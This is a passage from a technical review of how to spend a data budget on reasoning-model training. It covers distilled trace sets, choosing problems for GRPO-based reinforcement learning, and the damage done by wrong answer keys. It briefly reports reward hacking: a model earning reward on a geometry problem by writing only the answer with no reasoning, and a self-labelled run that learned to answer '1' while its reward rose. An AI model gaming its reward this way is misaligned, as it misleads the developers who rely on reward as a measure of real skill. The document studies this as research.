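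If the 16 points are measured from the easiest set, the student trained on easy problems scored about 35.5%. That is a gain of 19 points over the untrained student, compared with 35 for the hard set, so 500 easy problems recovered about 54% of the gain from hard ones. Traces for easy problems therefore helped considerably on a hard contest, but they recovered less than the 70–100% that Hase and colleagues found with exam questions. The easy set was also further from the test in style, since one of the hard sets came from the same contest.

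Harder problems also led to longer correct solutions, so the students trained on them saw more text and more examples of checking and backtracking. This experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) came closer in *NaturalThoughts* by selecting 10,000 traces that used a variety of reasoning strategies, such as backtracking and checking. The traces had much the same distribution of lengths as a random sample, but the student trained on them scored slightly higher on MATH-500, at 63.5% compared with 61.3%. Length can't explain that difference, although selecting long traces worked just as well on the same test.

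Guha and colleagues tried several ways of choosing questions to train a seven-billion-parameter student. For code, the best method was to have GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty and then keep the hardest. For mathematics and science, keeping the questions to which a model gave the longest answers worked better. The best filters improved results by about 4% for mathematics and 6% for code compared with choosing at random.

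Variety of subject helped less than one might expect. When Li and colleagues sampled evenly across topics, the student's score fell from 61.3% to 55.7% on MATH-500 and from 37.6% to 32.7% on GPQA Diamond. Guha and colleagues got better results from the one or two best sources of questions than from a mixture of 16. A developer who wants to improve a model at graduate-level chemistry probably shouldn't buy solutions in every branch of science just for balance.

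How a solution is written seems to matter about as much as how hard the problem is. Ye and colleagues took 500 LIMO problems with solutions from several sources and graded the solutions from one to five. Solutions that listed basic steps with little explanation and few checks got the lowest grade, and clear, detailed solutions with thorough checks got the highest. Students trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 and 12 points higher on MATH-500 than those trained on the worst. The problems were the same in every set, but the better solutions probably tended to be longer, since students trained on them wrote longer answers.

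### Larger sets still help smaller students

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller student, on traces from LIMO, s1K and their own pool. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the traces. The questions in their pool came from a collection of 2.8 million across many subjects. The table shows the results for random samples.

| Training set | Traces | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
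| None | 0 | 29.0% | 49.1% |
| LIMO | 817 | 34.0% | 56.5% |
| s1K | 1,000 | 36.9% | 59.4% |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 37.1% | 57.8% |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 37.6% | 61.3% |
| Random sample | 100,000 | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| Random sample | 500,000 | 48.3% | 72.3% |

With about a thousand traces each, a random sample did better than LIMO and roughly as well as s1K. The s1K comparison found random selection much worse, but it drew its random examples from a different pool and tested a much larger student on 30 contest problems, which may explain the difference. The questions Li and colleagues sampled from were also fairly demanding, so their random sample isn't a random sample of all problems.

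On both tests, the first 1,000 random traces accounted for about 40% of the gain from all 500,000. The next 9,000 added almost nothing on GPQA Diamond, where a difference of half a point is within the margin of error, but scores rose again with 100,000 and 500,000. The larger sets also involved many more training updates, because the student made almost as many passes through 100,000 traces (eight) as through 1,000 (ten). Some of the later gains may therefore come from longer training.

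Choosing difficult questions helped more when the set was small. Li and colleagues counted a question as difficult if DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning gave different answers. The student scored 39.7% on GPQA Diamond when trained on 10,000 such questions and 37.6% when trained on a random sample of the same size. The advantage was similar with 100,000 questions, but with 500,000 the random sample did better.

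The subject of the traces made a bigger difference. The same student reached 72.3% on MATH-500 with 10,000 traces from OpenThoughts3, a later release from the OpenThoughts project in which about 70% of the examples are mathematics. It got the same score with 500,000 traces from the general pool, which contains few problems like those in MATH. But with the OpenThoughts3 traces it scored only 33.9% on GPQA Diamond.

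Guha and colleagues also found that performance improved steadily as the training set grew from 316 examples to 31,600. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million examples, and it scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA Diamond. The set contains far fewer than 1.2 million questions, because the teacher model answered each question up to 16 times. If every question had 16 answers, there would be about 75,000 questions.

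In one comparison on science questions, Guha and colleagues held the training set at 31,600 traces and varied the number of answers per question. Training on about 2,000 questions with 16 answers each worked at least as well as training on 31,600 different questions with one answer each. A developer who can generate traces cheaply may therefore need to buy fewer questions.

More recent work with small students also shows gains well beyond a thousand traces, although they shrink. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B improved from 71.8% to 79.7% across five benchmarks as the training set grew from 16,500 to 88,900 traces, but the last two increases in size added less than half a point each. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a specialist mathematics model, started higher and gained only 2.7 points. Each model was trained only once at each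 size.

A larger student gained less from extra data. When Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, its GPQA Diamond score rose from 63.5% with 1,000 traces to 67.6% with 100,000. The additional 99,000 traces would cost around $4,000 at DeepSeek-R1's price of about four cents per GPQA answer, or almost $5 million from specialists charging $50 per trace.

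### What the student already knew

Ye and colleagues attribute LIMO's results to elicitation, arguing that a model with enough mathematics in its pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use that knowledge, however hard the target problems are. To test this, they trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 traces. It has the same architecture and parameter count as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but less and poorer mathematical text in its pretraining. After training, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and the newer model scored 57.1%.

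Some of this difference could have existed before training, but not most of it. The newer model started at 16.5% and gained about 41 points from LIMO, while the older one can't have gained more than 10. The same labels therefore produced at least four times the gain in the model that already had more mathematical knowledge.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) looks at a wider range of students. It argues that 800 examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics, and that they mainly change how it expresses itself. The word "Wait" appears 77 times in an average LIMO trace, usually where the writer stops to question a step. Students that improved greatly after training on these traces had already given words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" a reasonable probability where the traces use them, while the other students had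 found them very unlikely. That fits the finding in *Shape of Thought* that students learn more easily from text that resembles what they might have written.

LIMO and s1K, then, seem to elicit a habit of working longer and checking the results. This would explain why mathematics traces helped with science questions. It would also explain why the smallest sets work best with larger students, as the survey of test-time scaling reports, since larger students presumably have more knowledge to draw on. In reinforcement learning too, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Llama models depended heavily on the number of problems, while Qwen models did about as well with few as with many.

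A student that already reasons at length has the habit these demonstrations teach, so it would gain much less from another 817 of them. It may even get worse, as Fan and colleagues' model did on AIME 2025 after training on 1,000 shortened traces. The large gains came from chat models that knew a lot of mathematics but answered briefly, so a developer who starts from a current reasoning model shouldn't expect to repeat them.

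### How much depends on the teacher

LIMO and s1K are often cited as evidence for careful selection, but their traces also came from some of the best reasoning models of the time. Guha and colleagues changed the teacher but kept the same mathematics questions. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the student averaged 64.8% on three mathematics tests. It averaged 71.6% with traces from QwQ-32B, a smaller Qwen reasoning model, and only 49.0% with traces from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. This 23-point range is several times larger than the improvement from their best way of selecting questions.

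QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores eight points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems. QwQ-32B's style may have been easier for a student from the same Qwen family to learn, but Guha and colleagues did not isolate the reason. A specialist's expertise likewise doesn't guarantee that the developer's model will learn much from what the specialist writes.

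Guha and colleagues found no clear benefit from discarding wrong answers, which Ye and colleagues had taken care to do. They generated 63,200 traces, applied one of several filters, and trained a student model on 31,600 of those left. When they removed mathematics answers that a GPT model had rejected, the student averaged 61.4% on the mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% when they removed traces at random. The same check raised the science average slightly, from 46.7% to 48.3%. No filter did clearly better than keeping everything in mathematics, code or science, and they left the step out of their final procedure.

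This agrees with the earlier evidence on filtering. But the teachers were much stronger than the student and an imperfect model did the checking, so the result doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant.

### Buying hard solutions from people

Selecting these small sets cost more than their size suggests. Even at a tenth of a cent per attempt, having a model try 10 million problems once would cost the developer's whole $10,000. Generating a trace for each of the 59,000 examples in the s1K pool would cost about $2,400 at four cents each, which is affordable. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) aims to make the process faster, and builds a set of 1,000 medical traces from a pool of 37,698 questions. But if specialists wrote all 59,000 traces at $50 each, they would cost nearly $3 million and the developer would then discard 98% of them, so a developer buying human solutions has to choose the problems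 before paying for the traces.

A human trace like LIMO's would also cost much more than $50. At 7,100 tokens, it is roughly 5,000 words long. Writing it at 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, would take almost three hours and cost about $280 at specialist rates, so the $10,000 would buy only 36 traces. For $50, the developer gets half an hour of a specialist's time and probably a short solution that leaves out most of the checking, the kind Ye and colleagues graded lowest.

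A full trace may not be necessary for every problem. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only the closing part of each DeepSeek-R1 response, where the model presents its answer after reasoning. These labels were evidently short solutions, since the trained student's answers averaged about 320 tokens. The student scored 34.0% on GPQA Diamond, up from 29.0% before training, while training on the full responses instead gave 37.6%. Short solutions therefore gave more than half of the gain that full responses did.

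Using full reasoning traces for only some questions worked at least as well as using them for all. When Li and colleagues kept the full reasoning only for difficult questions, 36% of the set, and used short solutions for the rest, the student scored 38.9%. This was 1.3 points higher than with full traces for every question. The difference is within the margin of error, but the result suggests that a developer could pay for detailed reasoning on the hardest third of the problems and use short solutions for the others.

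The developer should use LIMO and s1K first, since both are free and public. If they bring out most of what the student already knows about science, the developer should judge specialist traces by what they add after that. None of these experiments measured that gain for human-written solutions. The huge NuminaMath set shows that buying many hard solutions can leave a model worse than before if they are badly suited to it.

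When a strong model can already solve the problems, it makes more sense to pay people for new questions and let the model write the solutions. At about $100 for a question with an answer and two specialist checks, the budget would cover nearly 100 questions, and 16 model-written traces for each would add only about $64 in total. Nobody has tested training on repeated answers to so few questions, and the student might soon stop learning from them. For problems that no available model can solve, the developer still needs specialists to write the traces. Asking them to record the checks they made and the approaches they abandoned would be sensible, even if that means buying fewer solutions.

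## Choosing which problems to label for reinforcement learning

RLVR needs answer keys but no traces. At $25 per key, the developer could buy keys to 400 existing graduate-level questions with its $10,000. But under GRPO, the student learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves, so some of those keys could be useless for training.

### How GRPO uses an answer key

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization and first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). After the student has attempted a problem several times, GRPO turns each solution's reward of 1 or 0 into a score known as its *advantage*:

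advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65, so GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero.

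For a student that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The last column below shows the average number of attempts the student needs to produce both a right and a wrong solution. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the formula as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Average attempts until both outcomes appear |
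|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 3 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 5 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 20 |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 100 |
| 0% or 100% | 0% | never |

The value of an answer key therefore depends on the student, and it is lower for problems the student almost always or almost never solves. But over a whole training run, very hard problems are probably more useful than very easy ones. A problem the student solves 95% of the time will soon reach 100% and stop contributing, while the success rate on one it solves 5% of the time can rise through the whole middle range as the student improves.

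Multiple-choice questions complicate the calculation because guessing also produces mixed groups. A student that knows no chemistry and guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so 90% of its groups are mixed. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that came before the lucky guesses, which adds noise. Open-ended questions are safer because the student is unlikely to guess the answer.

One way to deal with uniform groups is to discard them and draw new problems until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system that does this. Adding this step, the last of five changes to the training method, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. Discarding uniform groups makes better use of each update, but it doesn't recover the money spent on answer keys for the discarded problems.

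*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead gives hard problems more attempts, which makes sense when keys are expensive. A student with a 1% success rate on a problem needs about 100 attempts to solve it once. At a cent per attempt, that costs about a dollar, compared with $25 for another key. The student would have to repeat the attempts at each later update, but even ten rounds would cost less than a new key. More attempts don't help if the student can't solve the problem at all.

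### Training on the hardest tenth

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested which problems to use when a developer can train on only a tenth of a collection. They had each model attempt every GSM8K training problem five times and ranked the problems by success rate. They then trained separate copies of each model on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth from around the median, or a random tenth, with about 747 problems in each set. Every copy got 1,000 updates, each based on eight attempts at one problem.

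The table gives the gain on GSM8K's test questions in percentage points, with the share of updates that had a mixed group in brackets.

| Student | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (4%) | 26.7 (25%) | 29.5 (19%) | 34.2 (34%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (8%) | 24.3 (19%) | 34.9 (18%) | 39.4 (30%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (7%) | 28.5 (23%) | 36.2 (22%) | 37.3 (40%) |
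| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (21%) | 39.4 (42%) | 39.4 (39%) | 40.3 (55%) |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems worked best for every student, and for the first three it beat training on the easiest tenth by 22 to 31 points. Qwen3-4B got 37 useful updates out of 1,000 from the easiest tenth, compared with 341 from the hardest. Llama-3.1-8B, which started much lower on GSM8K, still failed some of the "easy" problems, so the choice of problems made little difference for that model.

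Pikus and colleagues attribute the advantage of hard problems to the larger number of mixed groups. Across students and training sets, the share of mixed groups accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in gains. This share can't be the whole explanation, because the first three students had slightly more mixed groups with the middle tenth than with the random tenth but gained 3 to 11 points less. The random tenth included some of the hardest problems, which may have produced larger gains per update.

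The other task, from BIG-Bench Hard, involves tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. Training on the hardest tenth again helped all three students most, with gains of 13.6 to 32.8 points. But the training pool had only 125 problems, so each tenth contained 12, and Phi-4 gained almost as much from any other tenth.

In a further test, they divided 1,000 GSM8K problems into 409 that a model solved less than 25% of the time and 591 that it solved at least that often. Qwen3-4B scored 84% after training on the harder 409, 70% after training on the easier 591, and 77% after training on all 1,000. The easier problems seem to have taken up updates that would have been more useful on the harder ones.

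### What this means for someone buying keys

Ranking problems by difficulty saves computing time but no money on labels, although the paper's title suggests a rule for spending a label budget. The researchers needed an answer key for every problem before they could rank them, so a developer who wanted the hardest 747 problems would have to buy all 7,473 keys. With $10,000 and a price of $25 per key, a developer could rank 400 graduate-level questions and train on the hardest 40, but would already have paid for the other 360.

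A developer who can't rank the problems by difficulty should compare the hardest tenth with a random tenth. The hardest tenth's advantage is then only about one to five points, and Phi-4's 1.1-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

"Hard" here also means hard for the model. A person could label these problems for the price of labeling grade-school ones, so the experiment doesn't show that problems that need specialist labelers are worth the higher price.

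The students' starting scores also look suspiciously low. Qwen3-4B gained 34.2 points, so it can't have started above 65.8%. Yet the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 87.8% on GSM8K for the version without instruction tuning, and *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B gets up to 95.6% on easy mathematics, depending on the language. Pikus and colleagues used models compressed to 4-bit precision, which may have lowered their scores. The models may also have run out of space or put the answer where the marking program didn't find it. If they did, part of the gain came from learning to finish and present an answer. The easiest tenth of the problems could hardly teach that, because the student already did it on those problems.

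There is very little evidence that the benefit extends to harder tests. With eight attempts at each of 15 questions from AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved five before training and six after training on the hardest tenth of the problems. The abstract reports gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in the results is 40.3 points.

### Finding useful problems before paying for them

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, also found that training on a small part of a collection can give most of the benefit of training on all of it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 MATH problems from the three harder levels and recorded its reward on every problem in each pass through the data. They then scored each problem by how closely its rewards followed the average as training progressed, and kept the 1,389 with the highest scores. A problem that the model solves every time scores zero, and one that it never solves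 usually scores below zero.

| Training set | Keys | Average of AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.5% |
| Random sample | 1,389 | 49.4% |
| Selected problems | 1,389 | 58.1% |
| Whole collection | 8,523 | 57.0% |

The random sample gave 54% of the gain from the whole collection, while the selected problems gave slightly more than the whole collection did. A developer who could identify those problems in advance would save 84% of the money. But selecting them first requires every key and a full training run, so this method is even less useful to a buyer than ranking by success rate. The training also used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of a group average, so somewhat different problems might suit GRPO.

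LIMR compares keys with traces on the same 7-billion-parameter student, which averaged 58.1% after reinforcement learning with 1,389 keys, 45.7% after fine-tuning on LIMO's 817 traces, and 38.0% after fine-tuning on s1K's 1,000. The MATH problems were closer to two of the three tests, and the comparison didn't include the larger students that did so well with LIMO and s1K. Still, for a small student that can already solve some of the problems, keys may be both better and cheaper than traces.

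*Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem developers actually face, which is choosing questions before anyone has answered them. Its method, SHIFT, has the student write one solution to each unlabelled question and measures how much the student's internal activations change between the start and end of its reasoning. SHIFT selects questions that produce a large change and differ from those already selected. The developer pays for answer keys only after this selection.

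They tested this on questions from the American medical licensing exam, whose answers are much closer to specialist labels than GSM8K's are. Qwen3-1.7B scored 32.9% without training and 52.2% after training on about 10,200 questions. Training on ten questions chosen by SHIFT raised the score to 50.4%, which is 90% of the full gain. Ten random questions raised it to 45.3% on average, or 64% of the gain. At $25 per label, ten questions would cost $250 to label.

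Ten questions can't have taught the student much medicine, so this is probably elicitation again. OLMo-3-7B, a stronger student, had less to gain on mathematics problems. It started at 81.1% and reached 81.7% with seven random keys, 83.7% with seven chosen by SHIFT, and 85.6% with all 350. The test had only 150 problems, so the differences between methods are uncertain.

A more obvious way to find medium-difficulty problems without answer keys is to choose those on which the student's attempts give different answers. Wu and colleagues also tried this, with 32 attempts per question. On the medical exam, it scored 0.8 points higher than random selection with ten questions and 0.3 points lower with twenty. Attempts can differ when the student is close to the right answer or when it is guessing, and telling these cases apart requires the answer key.

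### How hard is too hard

More recent work generally favours problems of medium difficulty for the student. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained two Qwen mathematics models on problems sorted by success in eight attempts. Medium problems gave the largest gains, easy ones smaller but steady gains, and hard ones the smallest. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full collection.

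The same researchers also compared training on problems that a model had solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. The larger sets included harder problems and almost always gave better results. Training on problems that the model hadn't solved in eight attempts gave erratic results and sometimes did harm. When the researchers trained on one such problem at a time, some improved the model and others made it worse. In one geometry problem, the model earned its reward by writing only the answer, 40, with no reasoning. Because GRPO gives a rare success such a large advantage, a single success reached by a shortcut can train the model to keep using that shortcut.

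This conflicts less with the results from Pikus and colleagues than the titles suggest. On the hardest tenth of GSM8K, their student models had mixed groups (some answers right, some wrong) in 30% to 55% of updates, so they must have solved many of those problems some of the time. Much of that tenth would count as medium difficulty by the standard of the later experiments.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K and let a problem influence an update only if the model's current success rate on it fell within a chosen range. Training only on problems solved in three to five of eight attempts gave 64.5%, about the same as ordinary GRPO at 64.4%. Starting with easier problems and working up to those solved in two to four of the eight gave 65.9%, but another 100 updates on problems solved in one to three lowered the score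 to 64.1%. All three repetitions showed this rise and fall, though the scores differ by less than two points.

Their data on how difficulty changed during training are more relevant to a label budget. Of 270 problems that started in the medium range, only 56 (21%) were still there at the end, and the average success rate across all tracked problems rose from 66% to 80%. Problems that suit the current model may therefore be too easy after a few thousand updates. Since an answer key stays valid throughout training, it makes sense to buy some for problems that are slightly too hard at first.

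Small models may not become capable enough to benefit from labels on hard problems. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, models trained only on the three easier levels of MATH did about as well as those trained on all five, with around 45% of the training steps. A random sample of all five levels, the same size as the easy set, did worse than the full collection, so the smaller number of problems wasn't what helped. The levels reflect human judgments of difficulty, so the more useful labels should also have been cheaper to produce.

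Labeling only easy problems can also be wasteful. According to *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), Bauer and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen3-4B on a counting task and found that a mixture of difficulties required as little as a fifth as many examples as easy problems alone. A mixture is also safer when the developer doesn't know in advance which problems the student can solve.

The developer could reduce that uncertainty by buying keys in two rounds. The first $1,000 would pay for 40 keys from several sources, and the student would attempt each problem 32 times. The developer would then spend most of the remaining $9,000 on sources where the student succeeds occasionally, perhaps 5% to 50% of the time. All of these experiments treated the keys as correct, but when specialists write the labels, a problem that the student never "solves" may have a wrong key. The developer could recheck the keys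 to those problems before buying more like them.

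## What wrong answer keys do to reinforcement learning

Rechecking answer keys is worth paying for only if wrong ones do harm, and in 2025 some researchers argued that they do very little. The best-known claim comes from *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR on keys that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) report in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the model's MATH-500 score came within 5% of its score with correct keys. If that held generally, developers would be wasting money by paying specialists for correct answers.

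Shao and colleagues took their wrong answer keys from the model's own attempts that had been marked wrong on a large set of mathematics problems. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 of these keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program didn't recognise the same answer in a different form.

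To remove the right answers, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the "wrong" keys with those lists, and had GPT-5 judge whether any remaining keys were valid answers in different notation. This excluded 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. They found no mistakes by the judge in a final sample of 100. But the cleaned set may still include a few right answers, because if only 16.4% of the original keys were right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right ones only about 1% of the time.

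The student trained on the cleaned set scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, 10 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, an easier contest in the same series. It did slightly worse than a student rewarded for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong. Wrong keys still raised the student's first-attempt score above the untrained model's, so Shao and colleagues were right that a model can improve without correct keys. But the improvement seems to come mostly from learning to present an answer. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each problem, the student trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

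Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong keys. The average loss in benchmark score was 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and rose steadily to 9.8 points with 100%. They found no safe level of noise. The student models' solutions also got shorter as noise increased, with the average on AIME falling from 1,343 tokens to 932.

Changing the algorithm didn't make up for wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang tried five modifications of GRPO with half of the keys wrong, including DAPO and a method designed for noisy rewards. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

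### Human errors in database queries

A model's failed attempts are a poor substitute for an expert's mistakes, so Zhu and Kang ran a second test on human errors. They took 600 random training tasks from BIRD, in which the student must turn a plain-English question into a database query. It earns a reward if its query returns the same result as the answer key's. One researcher proposed corrections to each task and another checked them. They corrected 372 tasks, or 62%. *SALUS* found errors in only 34% of its BIRD sample, so Zhu and Kang may have applied a stricter standard.

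They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The test questions came from a separate part of BIRD that had already been corrected. Every model scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original keys. The method designed for noisy rewards didn't help consistently here either, and made one model significantly worse.

This is the best available evidence for someone buying answer keys from people, because the errors are real and the student models are large. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, since many BIRD errors come from ambiguous questions or a misread database, and a careful second reader can often fix them without graduate-level expertise.

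### Why some wrong keys do more harm than others

A wrong key can affect GRPO only if the student sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a key *active* and call a key that the student never matches *inactive*. Suppose the expert's key is wrong and the student makes eight attempts at the problem. Three reach the right answer, two match the key, and three reach other wrong answers. The two that match the key get an advantage of +1.73 and the three right ones get −0.58, so training pushes the student away from the right answer. If none of the eight attempts matches the key, the problem has no effect on training.

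Zhu and Kang's training records fit this account. The student received about 2.5 times as much reward on the wrong keys as on the correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give.

Yang and colleagues tested the two kinds of key separately by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive keys, they used text that the student was very unlikely to write. For active keys, they replaced the right key during training with a wrong answer the student had just given. The table shows the average score on six mathematics tests and the score on GPQA Diamond. Before training, the student scored 24.8% and 14.1% respectively.

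| Wrong keys | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | GPQA Diamond, inactive | GPQA Diamond, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 37.4% | 30.3% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 29.8% | 25.3% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 28.8% | 24.7% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 26.3% | 24.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 27.3% | 12.6% |

Active keys did more damage at every level, and at 90% the student performed worse than before training. On GPQA Diamond, students trained with 30% to 70% active keys scored about 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options.

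The effect of inactive keys is harder to explain. If they only wasted attempts, raising their share from 10% to 30% would be like training on 560 good problems instead of 720, which shouldn't lower the score by six points. Yang and colleagues also trained on 4,000 problems with half of the keys inactive. Even with 2,000 right keys, the student scored only 40.5% on the mathematics tests, lower than with 720 right keys in the smaller set. Either inactive keys do more than waste attempts, or scores vary a lot from run to run.

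The 10% active row probably also overstates the harm a few expert errors would do. An expert's key stays the same throughout training, but these keys kept changing to match an answer the student had just written. Zhu and Kang's keys were fixed in advance, and making 10% of them wrong lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

Answer keys based on the student's own answers can make training collapse completely. Some developers avoid paying for keys by treating the student's most common answer to each problem as correct. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run of this kind in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to nearly everything. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. In a similar experiment, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that training became stable once the researchers left out the problems where the majority answer was wrong, which is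 good evidence that the wrong keys caused the collapse.

Students also seem to tolerate a moderate number of active keys. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced right keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, using 2,048 problems in most runs. With up to 30% wrong keys, test scores usually stayed close to those from clean training. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but they got worse at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama models. These results don't necessarily contradict Zhu and Kang, whose losses at 10% to 30% were small enough that their scores could also be called close.

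### Why random keys did worst

Results with random keys seem to contradict this explanation. Zhu and Kang also trained a student with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the key to every problem. It ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, far worse than with its own wrong answers as keys, and they stopped the run after two passes because performance was collapsing. If the explanation were right, the student should have stayed about as good as before, because it would seldom match a random key and the keys would be mostly inactive.

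The difference may be that this set had no right keys at all. The student made 16 attempts per problem. Even if it gave 16 different whole numbers, one would match the key only 1.6% of the time, or about once in a batch of 64 problems. Since the other 63 problems have no effect under GRPO, the whole update comes from one lucky guess, which gets an advantage of almost 4. Common training software also scales up small updates, which would make the guess count for more. Repeated over hundreds of updates, this could easily wreck a model.

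In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, even the set with 90% inactive keys had 80 correct ones, which provided a steady signal in the right direction. The student's own wrong answers also come from something like mathematical reasoning, so rewarding them at least encourages the student to work through a problem and finish. Zhu and Kang didn't test any of these explanations. If the explanations are correct, a few random errors among mostly correct keys should do much less harm than the results with purely random keys suggest.

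### When noise only slows learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much noise GRPO can take before it starts making a student worse. They consider a checker that sometimes rejects right solutions (false negatives) and sometimes accepts wrong ones (false positives). The quantity that matters is

J = share of right solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted

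A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that accepts 80% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. If a checker gives the wrong verdict with the same probability e on right and wrong solutions, then J = 1 − 2e, the same factor as in the squared rule for noisy yes-or-no labels.

The derivation starts from the average reward, which is higher for right solutions than for wrong ones by exactly J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average gap in advantage is J/σ. Let p be the share of the student's attempts that are wrong, and η the size of each training step. Rad and colleagues show that p then changes at the rate

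−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of J. The share of wrong attempts shrinks if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and grows until wrong attempts dominate if J is negative.

As long as J is positive, noise only slows learning, and the student eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but the delay can be long. Late in training, the share of wrong attempts falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect checker, where t is training time, but only 1/t with one that rejects some right solutions. Real training runs stop long before the difference disappears. When Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, it improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative, as predicted. But *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026),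 reports that after two passes at J = 0.3 the model scored 14.6% to 16.0%, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

The theory describes a faulty checker better than a wrong key, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the problem. When a problem's key is wrong, right solutions to it always fail. J is then zero if the student never matches the key and negative if it does. More training doesn't average this out, since the same key rewards the same mistake on every pass. The student can learn the right answer to such a problem only from other problems.

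Yang and colleagues give a threshold for this case. Wrong keys fail to take over early in training if their share is below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with right and wrong keys, and γ measures how much training on one problem raises the chance of a right answer to another. If G_c and G_n are equal, the threshold is 50% for γ = 1 and 20% for γ = 0.25. The threshold is lower when the problems have less in common, so it could be low for unrelated questions from every branch of chemistry. The proof also assumes that the student starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong answer in the key, which is often false for a hard problem.

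Gupta and Joshi think much of the disagreement about wrong keys comes from mixing up different kinds of error. In one study they review, Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. A flipped reward gives credit to every wrong answer, so no particular mistake gains much, whereas a wrong key concentrates all the reward on one mistake. Tolerance for flipped rewards also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

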